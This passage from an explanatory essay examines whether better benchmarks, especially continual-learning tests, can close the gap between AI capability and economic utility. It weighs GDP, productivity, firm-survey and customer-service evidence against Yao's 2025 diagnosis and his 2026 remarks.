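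Better-organised memory may still help. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) group an agent's past attempts by shared workflow and extract skills from each group. They report less forgetting and better transfer to new tasks than with existing methods, across 10 environments and more than 13,000 tasks. They tested their own method, so an independent comparison with the full history would be more convincing.

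These results give mixed support to Yao's expectation that such tests will force new inventions. The simplest extension of the recipe, keeping the history in the model's context, has so far been hard to beat. But the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* captured only a quarter of the possible gain, on sequences of a few dozen problems. The record of months of work would eventually exceed what a model can read at once, and the system would then need a way to select what to keep.

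### Had academia neglected the problem?

In his essay, Yao complains about missing benchmarks and also says academia lacked the courage to question the i.i.d. assumption. The second criticism is unfair, because a whole field, continual learning, studies systems that learn from one task after another. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers in this field have traditionally measured what such systems retain, forget and transfer, and they cite a 2021 robotics benchmark of this kind.

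The older research mostly did not involve language agents doing useful tasks, as Yao could point out, but there were exceptions before April 2025. ExpeL, a 2024 system described in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), extracts lessons from an agent's past tasks and reuses them. StreamBench, which appeared in June 2024, tests whether language agents improve with feedback over a stream of tasks. LifelongAgentBench came out a month after the essay, so its designers must have started earlier. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), its tasks build on one another and involve databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs.

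The complaint about benchmarks is more defensible. In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues still maintained that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed, although they were launching a new one, which gave them an obvious reason to think so. Their specific criticisms are more convincing. LifelongAgentBench relies on general skills, such as standard database commands, so a strong model may do well without learning anything during the test. SWE-Bench-CL, from 2025, comes closest to Yao's example because it arranges software issues into a sequence for each codebase. But it scores each issue only as solved or unsolved, and Asawa and colleagues consider that score saturated.

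### Why evaluators keep tasks separate

Researchers also have good practical reasons to test tasks separately, most obviously speed. METR needs about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model, but in theory it could finish in a day by doing them all at once. If each run took an hour, doing them one after another would take six weeks. Guan and colleagues tested only a few models because sequential runs are so slow and expensive.

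Separate tasks also make the uncertainty easy to calculate. If an agent solves 60% of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

In a sequence, one wrong lesson can hurt performance on many later tasks, so 100 results contain less information than 100 independent ones would. If every pair of results had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 16 points. The remedy is to repeat the whole sequence, which multiplies the cost. Asawa and colleagues ran most of their systems five times, and the 20.1% gain for GPT-5.4 with its full history still has a 95% confidence interval of ±9.1 points.

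The order of the tasks doesn't affect an i.i.d. score, but Qiu and colleagues found that it can change how much an agent learns. The evaluator's choice of order can therefore inflate the agent's score. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges its tasks from easy to hard, like a well-planned course, whereas real work arrives in whatever order customers and colleagues send it. Asawa and colleagues vary the order between runs, which reduces the problem but requires even more runs.

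Sequential tests cannot replace separate ones altogether in any case, because an evaluator needs the score without experience to calculate the gain.

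## Economic evidence and rival explanations of the gap

Better tests can solve the utility problem only if Yao was right that AI had changed the economy very little and that testing was the reason. He made the first claim in April 2025. Since then, American economic growth has sped up, and companies have spent heavily on AI.

### Output and productivity

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to AI infrastructure construction, software investment and consumer spending. Even in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic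 Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

This spending enters GDP at once, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Statisticians calculate GDP as

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. If a company buys $1 billion of imported chips for a data centre, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP stays the same. Paying American builders does raise GDP, and would do so even if the data centre then stood idle.

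In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation leaves out data-centre buildings, so AI spending probably added something overall, but much less than the investment figures suggest.

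Gains from *using* AI should show up in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), a figure that predates the upward revision to GDP. Quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

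That is healthy growth, but few economists give AI much of the credit. Those interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to strong output and slow growth in hours worked, and did not mention AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four Federal Reserve economists conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They do expect large effects eventually. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it misses the strong summer.

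The best hint of an effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so only about 6 percentage points of that growth are above its average.

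The sector employs 1.8% of workers, and each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for about 7% of national output. If AI caused all 6 points of the sector's unusual growth, it added roughly 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth that year. Even then, this figure may overstate the gains from using AI, because the sector includes companies that run data centres, whose output rises when they sell more computing for AI.

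### What a national total leaves out

GDP leaves out consumer surplus, which is the value people usually get from a purchase beyond its price, as the Cato Institute explains. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $100 to the subscriber, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80. AI can also lower GDP while making people better off. Someone who drafts a simple contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 saves that money, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee.

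So a small effect on GDP does not prove that AI has been little use. Yao allowed for this by limiting the claim to economics and GDP. But consumer surplus is a less convincing explanation for what happens inside firms. If AI lets a company do the same work in fewer hours, its output should rise or its hours should fall, and the statistics record both.

### Firms and workers

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

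The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even doubling what a person gets done in those hours would therefore raise their total output by less than 4%. Such estimates also depend on the executives' judgement, which may be as mistaken as that of the developers in METR's first trial.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their chatbot use in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, including software development, teaching and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about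 3% of their working time.

Most of the employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, so a simple refusal to adopt AI cannot explain the result. However, pay and hours are indirect measures of usefulness. A worker who uses the time saved to take a longer break or do the job more carefully has benefited, but the records would not show it. The study also predates agents that can do long tasks on their own, so it is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026.

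### Customer service

Yao uses customer service as an example of a job that autonomous tests misrepresent, and it is also a job where AI could be expected to replace people early. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centres and related firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*).

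Both can be true, since firms may be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones while the world total falls. The Philippine figure also covers other kinds of outsourced office work. But neither figure shows AI's effect on employment, because nobody knows how many people call centres would have employed without it. Customers may have switched to ordinary websites, or companies may have cut costs for unrelated reasons. A fall in employment also doesn't measure utility, because a company can replace its staff with a chatbot that serves customers worse.

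Better evidence comes from a single company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and most of the benefit went to less experienced workers.

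This assistant used a much weaker model than those of 2026. It was useful partly because its developers trained it on the company's own conversations and a person could discard its bad suggestions. That supports Yao's view that the user matters, and suggests that a company can benefit from AI without waiting for better benchmarks.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Two benchmarks are meant to measure something closer to economic value by testing models on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as lawyer, mechanical engineer and customer service representative. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.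 The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% in September 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animation and games. Each comes with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the projects (2.5%). The agents tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so that figure doesn't show what AI can do now.

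Both tests use realistic work, have the agent work alone, and treat each task as unrelated to the last. So neither of Yao's two complaints can explain why the first scores were near 50% on one test and near zero on the other a month later. The freelance projects were longer, and many required visual work that models did badly at the time. Choosing different tasks can apparently change the results far more than adding a simulated customer did in tau-bench.

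Even a high score on realistic work can go with a small saving, because somebody has to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person $H$ hours, checking the AI's version takes $r$ hours, and the person redoes it from scratch whenever the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, the average time is

$$T = r + (1 - p)H$$

If a task takes seven hours and checking the AI's work takes two, an AI that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 5.5 hours, saving about a fifth. An AI that succeeds 83% of the time cuts it to 3.2 hours, saving more than half. But if checking takes four hours, using the AI that succeeds half the time raises the average to 7.5 hours, which is slower than working without it. Neither benchmark's score includes checking time.

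### Four explanations

In 2025, Yao explained the gap by arguing that tests steer research towards the wrong abilities. The rapid rise in GDPval scores seems to count against this explanation, since researchers had supposedly spent years optimising for the wrong kind of test. Yao could reply that GDPval also tests models working autonomously, so progress on it may not carry over to work with customers and colleagues. That is a fair reply, but it means GDPval cannot settle whether his explanation is right.

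In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the earlier criticism of agent benchmarks, put more weight on organisations. They distinguish between inventing a model, developing products and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change their habits. They give the example of electricity, which took about forty years to benefit factories much because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole factory. They agree with Yao that benchmarks can mislead, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, but in their account better benchmarks would not make adoption much faster.

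Carollo and colleagues offer some support, finding that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise notes that productivity gains from technological revolutions run into frictions and take time.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects this explanation. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he argues that large companies have not transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are old-fashioned. A human employee improves by practising and learning from mistakes, while a model starts each session unchanged. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI Progress*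 (2025), he adds that companies would integrate an AI as capable as a human worker faster than a human hire, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes.

This is close to Yao's complaint about the Google engineer, except that Patel blames the model and Yao blames the test. The modest gains in *Continual Learning Bench* partly support Patel. But the customer-support assistant shows that a company can supply some of the missing familiarity by training a model on its records. Patel's argument also explains less about routine work that a new employee can do well within days than about jobs that take months to learn.

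The fourth explanation is that the gains are coming but do not show up in the statistics at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and 10 of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new technology. Production falls to 90 units, and statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity because they do not count the redesign as output. Once all 100 return to their usual work and produce, say, 115 units, recorded productivity jumps. The researchers estimate that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

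Early data can't distinguish a J-curve from a technology that doesn't work, which weakens this explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), a study of companies' earnings calls, finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, but the effects are not clear in the aggregate data. This is consistent with a J-curve, but also with managers telling investors what they want to hear. Recorded productivity has not shown the initial dip that a J-curve predicts, though other sources of growth could be hiding a small one.

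### Yao's remarks of January 2026

These explanations differ on what would happen if AI models stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's account and the J-curve both imply that the economic gains would continue for years as organisations caught up. Patel denies that today's systems would then transform the economy more than the internet did. If Yao's 2025 diagnosis fully explained the gap, most of it would remain, because the models would still lack the abilities that the tests left out.

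Yao addressed this question in January 2026, at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, and sided with the optimists about deployment. According to the translation in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), he said that even if all training stopped, deploying existing models in companies around the world could bring returns of 10 or 100 times and affect GDP by 5% to 10%. He said the effect at the time was still less than 1%.

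The shorter version in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has the same multiples and the same 1%, but not the 5% to 10%. In it, Yao speaks of deploying models *better*, which suggests that companies use AI badly. In Wallstreetcn he speaks only of deploying them, which suggests that too few companies use AI at all. Wallstreetcn's text is fuller and reads more like unedited speech, so it is probably the safer guide to what he said.

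The numbers are imprecise in either version. Ten times an effect of 0.5% to 1% is 5% to 10% of GDP, but a hundred times would be 50% to 100%. The larger multiple must refer to returns at particular companies or be a figure of speech. Yao gave no data for any of these estimates, though he said he learned the lesson as an intern at a company that sold to businesses.

Yao also said that people need to be taught to use AI tools. Both transcripts include this, as does the abridged one in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). There he says that people who can use the tools are replacing those who can't, more often than AI is replacing people. He thought teaching people to use them was the most meaningful thing China could do at the time.

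These remarks mostly revise the 2025 diagnosis. If current models could have ten times their present effect without being changed, something other than misdirected research causes most of the shortfall. Better tests could still help a company choose a model or decide which tasks to give it, but that is a much smaller role than the essay gave them.

Yao also withdrew part of the original puzzle. In the essay, he wrote that greater intelligence had stopped bringing greater utility. At the summit, he said that it still brought greater utility in business, with no sign of slowing, and that this took little innovation beyond larger pre-training and good training on real tasks. In Geopolitechs' version, his example was an engineer with ten tasks a day. One model gets nine right and another gets five. Mistakes take time and money to fix, so companies will pay a premium for the better model.

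He still saw a gap for consumers, because a product's popularity often has little to do with how intelligent its model is. He suggested that context often matters more than intelligence for these products. A chatbot can answer "What should I eat today?" much better if it knows that the weather is cold, which neighbourhood the user is in and what the user's spouse likes. A benchmark that left out this context would miss most of the improvement, so this part of the 2025 argument still holds. He also still disliked rankings, and remarked that Claude might not top the programming leaderboards but that everyone knew it was among the most usable models.
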